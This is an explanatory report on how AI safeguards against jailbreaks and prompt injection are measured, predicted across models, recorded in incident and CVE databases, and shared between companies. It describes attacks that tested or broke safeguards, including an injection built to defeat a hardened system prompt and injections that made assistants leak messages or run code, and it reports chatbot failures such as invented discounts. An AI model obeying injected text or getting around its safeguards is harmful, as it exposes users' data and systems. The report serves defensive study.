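The safeguard was a single worked example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. Helm, Liu and Yang prepared 220 such examples with refusals from five models that rarely comply, including Claude 3 Haiku. They chose 23 source models, which they call development models. They tested all 220 examples against 99 attacks on each model and kept the example that gave that model the lowest attack success rate. This took 21,780 prompts per model, or about 500,000 in total.

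Each target model received the example chosen on the development model nearest to it on the map. The effect is the same difference as before, with a borrowed safeguard:

effect = target's attack success rate without an example − its rate with the example chosen on its nearest development model

coverage = average effect over all target models

Coverage describes a set of development models. A set has high coverage if the examples chosen on it protect the other models well.

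On 30 target models, the borrowed examples lowered the attack success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points. Examples from a randomly chosen development model from the same provider lowered it by 28.6 points. The reported gain of 4.1% is the difference between these figures in percentage points, which makes the reduction about a seventh larger.

A model's provider is a poor guide to how a safeguard will affect it, which is consistent with a result on capability tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted models' missing scores from the scores of other models. Predictions were more reliable when the data included similar models and recent results, but sharing a provider made no clear difference.

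### How much the matching adds

The 4.1-point gain is the largest that Helm, Liu and Yang found across seven settings, which used maps of one to sixteen dimensions and the original distances. The gains in the other six ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points. With eight dimensions, which an earlier version of the paper used, the gain was 2.0 points and not quite significant (p = 0.068).

These figures come from a judge that checks for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, the reductions were 22.1 points with the nearest development model and 21.2 with one from the same provider, a gain of only 0.9 points. The gain stayed between 0.4 and 1.5 points across the seven settings.

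Across 51 target models, using the nearest development model instead of a random one improved protection by only 1.7 to 3.8 points under the phrase-based judge. Most of the protection therefore came from having a reasonably good refusal example, whichever model it was chosen on.

The quality of the example may matter more than how it is matched to the target. The average reduction was 27.6 points when every target received the best single example and 28.2 points with nearest-neighbor matching. Nobody could have identified the best single example in advance, but one example was the best choice for about 40% of the target models. An earlier version of the paper concludes that better examples would help more than better choices of development model.

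The study did not measure how much protection a target loses by using a borrowed example instead of one found by a full search on that target. Measuring this would have meant running the search on all 51 targets, which would have taken about 1.1 million more prompts. It is therefore plausible but untested that tuning a safeguard on a few development models gives most of the benefit of tuning it for every model.

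The examples also reduced the share of harmless prompts the models answered from 73% to 41%. This 32-point drop was about as large as the drop in successful attacks, so much of the measured protection may come from models refusing more of everything. The selection method encouraged this because it picked the example with the lowest attack success rate, regardless of its effect on harmless prompts. A company using the method would need to add a limit on refusals of harmless requests, and the best example might then differ more between models.

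### Why three development models were enough

Helm, Liu and Yang also tested how many development models are necessary, using a standard procedure to pick models near the centers of groups on the map. Using three models gave 93% of the gain from using all 23 under the phrase-based judge and 99% under the language-model judge. Searching for examples on three models takes about 65,000 prompts, compared with 500,000 for all 23.

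They suggest that the models fall into about three behavioral groups. The groups are very uneven:

| Group | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | 67 | Most models from most providers |
| Reasoning models and small to mid-sized open models | 12 | o1, o4-mini, Qwen3 14B |
| Models that rarely comply and refuse in an unusual way | 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-5, Inflection 3 Productivity |

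The evidence for exactly three groups is weak. Dividing the models into three groups scored 0.250, compared with 0.242 for four or five, on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones. A simpler reason why three development models suffice may be that a few examples work well on almost every model.

The results from the 100 versions of Gemma support the same conclusion. Of the 21 versions used as development models, 10 yielded the same example. Borrowed examples beat random ones on 87% of targets, but borrowing from the nearest version instead of a random one added only 1.1 points. The system prompts still had a large effect on the attack success rate without an added example, which ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across versions.

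### Finding vulnerable models with 50 prompts

The map can also help a company decide which models need a safeguard most. Helm, Liu and Yang tried to identify the quarter of models with the highest attack success rates after sending each new model only a few of the 2,622 prompts. For each new model, they combined the share of those few prompts that succeeded with an estimate based on the known rates of nearby models on the map.

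With 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set, the combination scored 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25. With 10 prompts, it still scored 0.84.

But most of the saving at 50 prompts comes from ordinary sampling. If an attack succeeds half the time, 50 random prompts already give the rate with a standard error of about 7 points, which is enough to separate very vulnerable models from very resistant ones. The combination gave the direct sample 73% of the weight at this size, and using the map reduced the average error by only 0.2 points. With five prompts, it reduced the error by 4.9 points. The scores under the language-model judge show the same pattern:

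| Prompts sent to the new model | Map only | Direct sample only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The map is therefore most useful when a company has very many systems to screen or when each answer is expensive to obtain or judge.

The method comes from work on ordinary benchmarks. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) used stored answers from other models to predict a new model's score with fewer questions. It required all the models to have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by also comparing answers to similar questions. This could matter for safeguards, since two testers seldom use the same attacks, but the study predicted benchmark scores, not safeguard effects.

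### One hardened prompt on five models

An average over many models does not show how much a company's own model will gain. A smaller study that reports results for each model shows how uncertain a prediction for a single model can be.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, connected language models to a logic solver, a program that gives provably correct answers to certain yes-or-no questions. The model only has to report the solver's verdict to the user. An attacker hides text in the formula, or in a note beside it, to make the model report the opposite conclusion. As a safeguard, the researchers used a hardened system prompt telling the model that the formula and notes are untrusted and that nothing in them can override the verdict. Each of five open models faced four kinds of injection, 24 times each, with and without this prompt:

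| Model | Attack success without the safeguard | With it | Effect | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% | 27 points | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% | 47 points | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% | 67 points | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% | 30 points | 56% |

The prompt helped on every model, but by very different amounts. Without it, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. With it, four times as many succeeded on Llama as on DeepSeek-R1. Someone who knew only the starting rates could not have predicted this difference.

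### The average model and the next model

The mean relative reduction is 79%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. From these figures we can calculate two intervals. One is for the average reduction over all models of this kind, and the other, called a prediction interval, is for a single model that nobody has tested. If the reductions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then for *n* tested models:

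95% interval for the average = 79 ± *t* × 16 / √*n*

95% interval for the next model = 79 ± *t* × 16 × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The multiplier *t* accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only a few models. It is 2.78 for five models and approaches 1.96 as the number of models grows. With five models, the interval for the average runs from 59% to 99%, while the interval for a sixth model runs from about 30% to the maximum of 100%. Reporting only the interval for the average would make the safeguard's effect on a new model look much more predictable than it is.

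More records do not solve the problem. Here is what would happen if researchers tested more models and found the same mean and standard deviation:

| Models tested | Interval for the average | Interval for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59–99% | 30–100% |
| 20 | 71–86% | 45–100% |
| 100 | 76–82% | 47–100% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 48–100% |

With 100 models, we would know the average reduction to within about three points. But a buyer with a new model would still have to allow for a reduction anywhere from 47% to 100%, because the reduction itself varies between models. In the formula for the next model, adding records shrinks the 1/*n* term but doesn't change the 1.

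Running more attacks on each model would not narrow the prediction much either, because with 96 runs per model in each condition, chance accounts for only about an eighth of the variance in the five reductions. To narrow it, researchers need to find out which properties of a model correlate with the size of the effect. One candidate is distance on Helm, Liu and Yang's map. In an earlier version of their analysis, borrowed examples tended to work less well the farther the target was from the development model.

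The interval for the sixth model is itself uncertain. Medical researchers use similar intervals when they combine trials. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated how well these intervals perform with 3 to 100 trials. A 95% prediction interval should contain the next trial's true effect 95% of the time, averaged over many such intervals. With few trials, most intervals cover almost every possible new effect but a minority cover far fewer than 95% of them, and a reader who sees one interval cannot tell which kind it is.

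The usual medical formula, discussed in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, uses a larger multiplier and would put the lower limit for the sixth model at about 26%. It also assumes a normal distribution, which can't be quite right here, because the calculated upper limit for the sixth model is 128% and a safeguard can't prevent more than 100% of the attacks that would succeed without it.

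Working with the logarithm of the share of attacks that remain avoids this impossible result. But the interval then runs from a 99% reduction in the attack success rate to almost a tripling. It is this wide mainly because Qwen's 1% is a single success in 96 runs. Five records are too few to show which calculation is better. A cruder estimate doesn't assume a curve. If the sixth model is drawn from the same population as the other five, there is a one in six chance that the safeguard helps it less than it helps any of them.

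### When the next model is different

All these calculations assume that the new model resembles the tested ones, but newly released models, for which companies most want predictions, often don't. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a benchmark from 50 of its questions, using 19 benchmarks. When the known and new models were drawn at random from the same group, a simple method that learned from the known models' scores cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the new model's scores on the 50 questions. When the new models were better than all the known ones, most methods did no better than averaging.

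One method still helped modestly. It uses the known models to predict the new model's remaining answers, then corrects the prediction with its 50 real answers. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) presents methods that are more accurate for models similar to those used to fit them, but finds that most methods do worse than a plain random sample on stronger models.

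Predictions can also be less accurate for new kinds of model. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), prediction errors varied considerably between periods and were larger for reasoning models than for others. One approach, in which a judge model directly compares two models' answers, still worked on more capable models and on closed ones. Predicting results for new models may therefore be feasible, but a method's accuracy on last year's models is weak evidence of its accuracy on this year's.

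Zeng and Papailiopoulos had more success with capability scores. For each of 27 models, they used only data from before its release and five of its own scores to predict its other scores, with a median error of 4.8 points. This is consistent with the findings of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, who asked a different question: whether prediction beats a small direct test.

Capability scores are also unusually regular. Two underlying numbers explained more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared. Safeguard effects may not be as regular. They are also harder to predict because each effect is the difference between two rates. If each rate had an independent error of this size, the typical error in the difference would be almost 7 points.

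Helm, Liu and Yang tested their predictions by repeatedly splitting one collection of models at random, which is easier than predicting results for a model unlike those in the collection. The collection includes GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but none of the strongest current models. With a map, a company can at least see when its model is far from every development model and decide not to rely on the prediction.

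A change in the attacks can invalidate a prediction even for a model that has already been tested. Huang and Deng wrote an injection designed to persuade the model that the hardened prompt's warning did not apply. Averaged over the same five models, it succeeded 64% of the time without the safeguard and 43% with it, a relative reduction of 33%. With the fixed injections, the safeguard had cut the success rate from 61% to 14%. The intervals in the table are for the next model under the same fixed injections, so they don't account for a change in the attacks. Helm, Liu and Yang used only the last message of attacks written as longer conversations, so their results have a similar limit.

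Tools and instructions also matter. Most of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues moved from a simple agent program to commercial ones failed on the commercial ones, and the 100 versions of Gemma show how far a system prompt alone can shift the starting rate. A prediction for a bare model may therefore be wrong for a product built on it. Results for refusal examples also provide little evidence about filters or training, which Helm, Liu and Yang did not test.

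Even a small direct test can be more informative than a prediction from a few other models. Suppose the hardened prompt lowers a new model's attack success rate from 61% to 13%, close to the average in Huang and Deng's study. With 50 independent attacks with the prompt and 50 without it, a company would measure the relative reduction to within about 16 percentage points either way. The prediction from the other five models was uncertain by 48 points either way before the range was capped at 100%.

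## What incident and vulnerability databases record and leave out

Public databases hold thousands of reports of AI failures, and security researchers have shared records of software flaws since 1999. The people who set up these databases wanted to document harm or get software repaired, and few entries show what effect a safeguard had. A company that can't run its own tests can therefore seldom use them to learn how a safeguard worked elsewhere.

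### Harm that happened and weaknesses someone could use

An incident is harm that has happened, while a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause harm. Suppose an email assistant will forward private messages whenever an incoming email contains instructions to do so. The assistant is vulnerable from its first day of use, but no incident occurs until someone sends such an email and private messages leak. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an incident. An incident can also happen without an attacker. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an Air Canada customer who paid too much after the airline's chatbot gave false information about a discount.

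Security specialists use "incident" more broadly. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how people report attacks on AI systems, adopts a definition that includes events that only might have endangered a system. It also distinguishes a vulnerability from a weakness, which is a type of fault. For example, one weakness is that language models can mistake text in an email for an instruction. If an assistant can be made to forward private messages as a result, it has a vulnerability.

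### What one entry contains

The main databases differ in what they describe and where they get it. The counts are from June 2025 and come from a revised version of Bieringer and colleagues' paper:

| Database | What one entry describes | How it gets there | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event, with its sources, the companies involved and category labels | People submit reports, many of them news stories, and editors review them | Over 1,000 |
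| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | A harmful event | From news and research papers | Over 4,500 |
| AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) | A failure or flaw in an AI system | From news, research papers and other databases | 53 |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An attack, with the techniques the attacker used | From news and research papers | 31 |
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | A flaw in a named software product | Someone reports the flaw, and an authorized organization, often the supplier, gives it a number | Not counted |

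CVE is far larger than the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new records for 2025, nearly all of them for ordinary software. MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains CVE, also maintains a list of weakness types, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024). Its entry covering prompt injection describes the type of fault but doesn't list the products that have it.

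Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, including the first four in the table. Only three of the nine accept direct submissions, and only those three have entries that other people can reproduce. None of the first four in the table is among the three. An OECD reporting format has 29 fields on matters such as who was harmed and how. None covers the attacker or the weakness the attacker used, so a tester could not rebuild an attack from these fields.

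### Following one software flaw through CVE

vLLM is a program that companies use to run language models on their own servers. In early 2026, researchers found a flaw in it, numbered CVE-2026-22778. According to the news digest Last Week in AI, an attacker could send vLLM a link to a malicious video and then run any code on the server. The attack combines two faults. One reveals where the program keeps things in memory, and the other lets the attacker write data outside the space reserved for it.

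Version 0.14.1 fixes both flaws, according to Last Week in AI. Operators who can't upgrade immediately can switch off video models, restrict network access and require a key, although these steps don't remove the flaws. An operator who has never heard of the researchers can check which version is running and upgrade if it is older than 0.14.1, because every copy of a given version contains the same code.

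Even for software, a CVE record doesn't show how urgently an operator needs to fix a flaw. Speakers at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026) made this point, and one described CVE as a way of naming flaws. Other organizations add severity scores, and each company has to work out whether an attacker could reach the flaw in its own setup. For example, an operator whose server handles no video may face little risk from a flaw in video processing.

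### The same record for a jailbreak

Now suppose a researcher reports a role-play jailbreak that succeeds in 30% of attempts on model A and 5% on model B, and in none of 20 attempts on model C. Here is what happens to the main fields:

| Field | Flaw in vLLM | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | vLLM | Models A and B, possibly C, and products built on them |
| Affected versions | Before 0.14.1 | A success rate for each model version, which also depends on instructions, filters, settings and judge |
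| How an operator checks | Look up the installed version | Try the jailbreak many times |
| Fix | Corrected code | More training, a filter or new instructions, with a different effect on each model |
| Fixed version | 0.14.1 | None, only versions with a lower success rate |

Even the list of affected products is unreliable. If the researcher had tried the jailbreak 20 times on model B, there is a 36% chance that every attempt would have failed and the record would have listed B as safe. Model C's true success rate could still be almost 14%. One product built on model A may be safe because its own filter catches the jailbreak, while another product built on the same model is vulnerable.

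The "fixed version" field is worse. Suppose the developer of model A trains it to resist this jailbreak, and the success rate falls from 30% to 3%. A record that can only mark a version as affected or unaffected can't show this large improvement. Readers will expect a rate of zero if the new version is listed as fixed, and will see no difference from the old one if it is listed as affected. An attacker may also raise the rate again by rewording the prompt, even if the model hasn't changed.

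*Securing AI*, an older paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, noted that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partial fixes and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommended that disclosures emphasize ways to limit the damage. MLCommons similarly states that developers can make jailbreaks less frequent and less harmful but cannot prevent them completely.

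Bieringer and colleagues go further and argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is bound to fail. Attacks of the same kind work on almost every model, so they see little point in recording that a weakness exists. Reports should instead show which weaknesses attackers actually use, and describe the system in more detail. It can also be impossible to tell whether a failure came from the training data, a reused model or the surrounding code. And a company that wants to keep its model secret can't let others reproduce the failure.

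The earlier sections support much of this, because the same attacks often work on many models but at very different rates. But existing methods work for some attacks on AI products. A prompt injection in the coding tool Cursor allowed an attacker to run any code on the user's computer. Cursor published an advisory and patched the product, as it would have for any other flaw. The company only had to stop a successful injection from running code, not make its models immune to prompt injection.

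### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

NVIDIA explains that CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It argues that individual models usually should not get CVE numbers, because the real vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses them.

A CVE working group on AI has been drafting more specific guidance since August 2024. According to the security company Zafran, the group concluded early on that a prompt injection should generally not receive a CVE number if it only gets past a detector, but can if it exposes personal data or hidden functions. The group has also drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection and harmful code hidden in model files, according to CVE Board minutes. The group thinks most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves.

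By these standards, a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to write something harmful would rarely qualify for a CVE number, while a prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak messages might. A model with no CVE numbers may therefore have strong or weak safeguards.

"AI vulnerability" can also mean an ordinary software flaw that AI helped to find, and the July forum was about flaws of this kind. The US government began taking reports for an "AI vulnerabilities clearinghouse" the same month. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), which mentions the clearinghouse, is about AI speeding up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws in general.

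Counts of AI-related CVE records include flaws in the software around models. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* puts 876 records under "AI model security", but that group includes flaws in programs that run models, such as vLLM's competitors. Several 2026 entries in AVID are copies of CVE advisories, including one for a flaw that lets attackers delete files through an image-generation program. More entries of this kind don't mean that models have become easier to jailbreak.

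An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, has proposed a separate severity scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades them by the capabilities an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to use. Such a grade would help a developer decide which jailbreak to deal with first, but it wouldn't show whether the same remedy will work on another developer's model.

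### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Someone who discovers a jailbreak usually has to report it to the company concerned. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found no reporting channel at all for 96 of the companies (36%), not even a security email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers then counted how often these policies included or excluded each kind of flaw:

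| Kind of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern resembles CVE's. Companies accept flaws that break a familiar security rule and often exclude those that only produce bad text. Their reasons match the fields that failed in the jailbreak record. Meta excludes problems that testers cannot consistently reproduce. OpenAI says that problems with its models are not flaws it can fix directly. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

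Companies may still address problems that their bounty programs exclude. Eight companies, including OpenAI, direct reports about AI behavior to a separate channel that offers no reward. Anthropic asks for reports about the safety of its models. Cursor patched the injection described above, although its policy doesn't mention AI. Companies may also find and fix flaws through undisclosed internal tests.

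AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers often have no way to report jailbreaks, that most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers grade reports by unclear standards. If so, the best evidence of how a jailbreak was fixed will often stay inside one company.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Incident databases and companies' reporting channels therefore collect largely different kinds of reports, and someone who consulted only one would get a distorted picture of how AI systems fail.

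### An expert ranking against 7,714 records

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a list of security risks that many companies use to decide what to defend against. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, bases the list mainly on practitioners' votes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of the project, checks the votes against 7,714 public records. They used three language models to sort the records into 20 risk categories and ended up with 6,639 labeled records.

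Lambros and Wilson call these records incidents, but 6,297 of the 6,639 (95%) come from CVE and two other databases of software flaws. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a collection of AI-related harms and controversies that relies on news coverage. Most of the records therefore describe weaknesses that someone could exploit, and many may never have harmed anyone. Lambros and Wilson found the security records by searching for AI-related keywords, which also brought in a lot of irrelevant material. In a hand-checked sample of 1,200, about 38% belonged to none of the 20 categories.

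After correcting for labeling errors, they compared the ranking by records with the ranking by about 29 experts. Agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may be unrelated. These were some of the largest differences:

| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
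| Planting false information in an agent's memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through an agent's connections to tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the records because companies actively defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed. If so, the low rank would be evidence that safeguards work. But prompt injection would rank just as low if victims didn't notice the attacks, suppliers repaired the damage quietly or CVE declined to give the flaws a number. We can't tell from the records which of these is happening. The two risks to agents may simply be too new to have produced many reports.

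The labels are another weakness. Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 incidents involving AI agents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. They call this modest corroboration, which seems generous. In the main set, 93% of the records labeled as prompt injection belonged in that category, compared with 13% of those labeled as flaws in the databases that many AI systems search for relevant text. One reviewer checked the sample of 1,200 records. When labeling from the text alone, the reviewer disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, and still overruled it on 553 records after seeing the models' votes.

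OWASP's official 2026 list weights expert votes at three quarters and the records at one quarter, and prompt injection still ranks first. The quality of the records makes it hard to justify giving them more weight.

### Would existing filters have caught the failures?

Some incident reports contain enough detail for a test. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, looking for text conversations with chatbots where all or much of the exact wording was public and the evidence was credible. Only 68 met these criteria. For each, they also wrote a corrected version in which the user says the same thing but the chatbot answers properly.

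They then ran ten moderation tools on both sets, along with three general-purpose models that they had instructed to act as moderators. A good tool would flag all 68 original conversations and none of the corrected ones. Here are some of the results:

| Tool | Original conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
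| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with instructions | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 61 | 5 |

Of the ten moderation tools, LLM Guard caught the most failures, but it also flagged half of the corrected conversations. OpenAI's tool raised no false alarms but missed 60 of the 68 failures. It missed so many partly because the most common failure was false information, which made up more than a third of the incidents. Most moderation tools look for toxic or dangerous content and can't check whether an airline offers a certain discount.

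The general-purpose models did much better, but they had two advantages. Their instructions listed the categories of failure that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these incidents. And GPT-4o had written the first drafts of the corrected answers, so it may have been less likely to flag them. The comparison also favors some of the ordinary tools. For tools that could not process whole conversations, the researchers counted a flag on the user's message as a success in the original version but ignored the user's messages in the corrected one.

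Le Jeune and colleagues asked how many incidents these tools would have prevented, but the test only partly measures this. A flag prevents harm only if the operator acts on it in time. The conversations also come from particular chatbots, some very old, such as Microsoft's Tay from 2016, so a tool's score on them may not carry over to a current model's answers. The set is so small that each case changes a tool's detection rate by 1.5 percentage points, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using it as a quantitative benchmark.

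All 68 cases are also failures. Conversations that the chatbots handled well never became incidents, so nobody can use the set to estimate how much any existing safeguards helped.

### Why incident counts cannot measure a safeguard

The databases contain some of the failures but no count of attempts, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from them. The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

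recorded incidents = number of uses × share of uses that go wrong × share of failures that someone reports

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year, 1 use in 100,000 goes wrong, and 10% of the failures reach a database. That makes 100 failures and 10 entries. The company then adds a safeguard that halves the failure rate to 1 in 200,000, while use grows to 40 million. Now there are 200 failures and 20 entries, twice as many as before, even though the safeguard worked. If journalists also lost interest and only 2% of failures reached the database, there would be 4 entries, and the safeguard would look better than it was. The database shows only the number of entries, not the amount of use, the failure rate or the share of failures reported.

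News coverage affects which failures appear in incident databases as well as how many. Piao and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database favors newsworthy events. Misinformation is easy to notice and politically interesting, whereas a company may quietly fix a security flaw or never detect an attack. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of company mentions in their set of incidents. Its products may fail more often, but their very large number of users and heavy press coverage could also explain that share.

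Most entries also lack the details needed to apply their lessons to another system. A RealHarm entry contains the conversation, its language, its source, the type of failure and a short description of the chatbot, such as "a helpful assistant" with a certain name. It has no fields for the model's version, the system prompt or the filters in place, and these details are usually not public. Lambros and Wilson published their labels with their own numbering instead of the CVE numbers, so readers can't trace a label to the original record to see which product it concerns.

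Databases record what happened after a failure even less often. In RealHarm's review, 69% of incidents led to no change in how the operator ran the system, 19% led to a patch, and 12% led the operator to shut the system down. Nobody repeated the conversations after the patches to check whether the failures still occurred, or how often, so even a complete record of patches would not show whether they worked.

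### What the databases are still good for

Companies still need CVE for ordinary software, even if their main concern is jailbreaks. A filter running on an old version of vLLM does little good if an attacker can take over the server with a video link. Companies can quickly check the programs around a model against CVE, and the result applies to everyone who runs the same version.

Even in an incomplete database, a single well-documented incident can also show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory. A regulator can cite the Air Canada case, for example, to show that a chatbot can invent a company's discount policy. But a regulator who finds no entry for a kind of failure has learned very little about whether it happens.

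The databases are most useful to safeguard testers as a source of test cases. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the number of possible attacks is practically unlimited, and that reports of real attacks can help testers decide where to start. They propose that companies collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would spread out the work of preparing the data and give developers time to adapt. Other developers could then run the same inputs on their own systems. Attackers could also use such a collection, which is why the organizers of the Arena kept their most dangerous attacks private.

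A company can already do something similar with the conversations in RealHarm. For example, an airline could take the cases in which a chatbot made false promises, adapt them to its own fares, and run each one 20 times on its current system, with and without a new safeguard. It should also include ordinary questions about fares to check that the chatbot still answers them.

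## Sharing safeguard results between companies

An airline that ran this test would learn how much the safeguard helped on its own system. Public databases don't record this information. Other companies could use the result, but the airline would have no obvious place to send it. Most schemes for sharing safety information between companies cover attacks, and some also cover the design of safeguards.

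Suppose a company discovers a prompt injection that makes its email assistant forward private messages, and builds a filter to stop it. Sharing the attack would let other companies test whether their own assistants are vulnerable, and sharing the filter's design would let them try the same defense. The company could also share a safeguard outcome record, which lists the system the filter protected, the attacks the company ran with and without the filter, and how many succeeded in each case. Without this record, other companies have little reason to expect the filter to help, and they can't tell if it barely helped the company that built it.

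### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most capable models. The Forum had six members in mid-2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

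| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data and other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security. For example, a member that receives a jailbreak may use it to improve its defenses against known attacks, test its models, or generate training examples that close a known gap.

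The three categories describe dangers, and none is specifically for safeguard results. Members do seem to exchange some safeguard designs, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions "enhanced safety protocols" and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

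In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it has published very little evidence for this. In its announcement, progress update and May brief, it doesn't say how many jailbreaks members shared, which safeguards they changed or how far any attack success rate fell. The improvements may well be real, and confidentiality may explain the lack of detail, but the Forum could publish totals without revealing any attacks. For instance, it could report how many shared jailbreaks worked on at least one other member's model when they arrived, and how many still worked three months later.

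The agreement is also deliberately limited to large risks to public safety and national security, so it would not cover a chatbot that invents discounts. The airline also could not join. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of frontier models.

Three of the members have also begun to cooperate more closely. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The three companies plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Such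 tests would measure how well each company's finished system resists attacks, but not how much any one safeguard contributed.

### Who receives the attacks

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had more precise rules for sharing attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attack data for its own models and for the open models in the contest. They gave the government institutes in the UK and the US all the attack data.

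These rules limit how far attacks spread, but they also keep some of the most useful attacks from other developers. Anthropic receives the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, but OpenAI and Google do not, even though many of those attacks also work on their models. Dziemian and colleagues partly solve this by running the full set of attacks on request, so a developer can learn how its model does against attacks on other companies' models without receiving the text. A developer that requested two runs, one with a new safeguard and one without, would have most of an outcome record.

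In 2024 MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains CVE, started a scheme that gives contributors anonymized reports of AI incidents. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to contribute. But if the reports omit the model's name and version, readers can't judge how similar the system is to their own.

A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would collect much more detail. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes NVIDIA, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft for comment on August 4, 2026. Members would report incidents in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission or exposes confidential information, along with certain near misses. They would also have to keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the permissions it had, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

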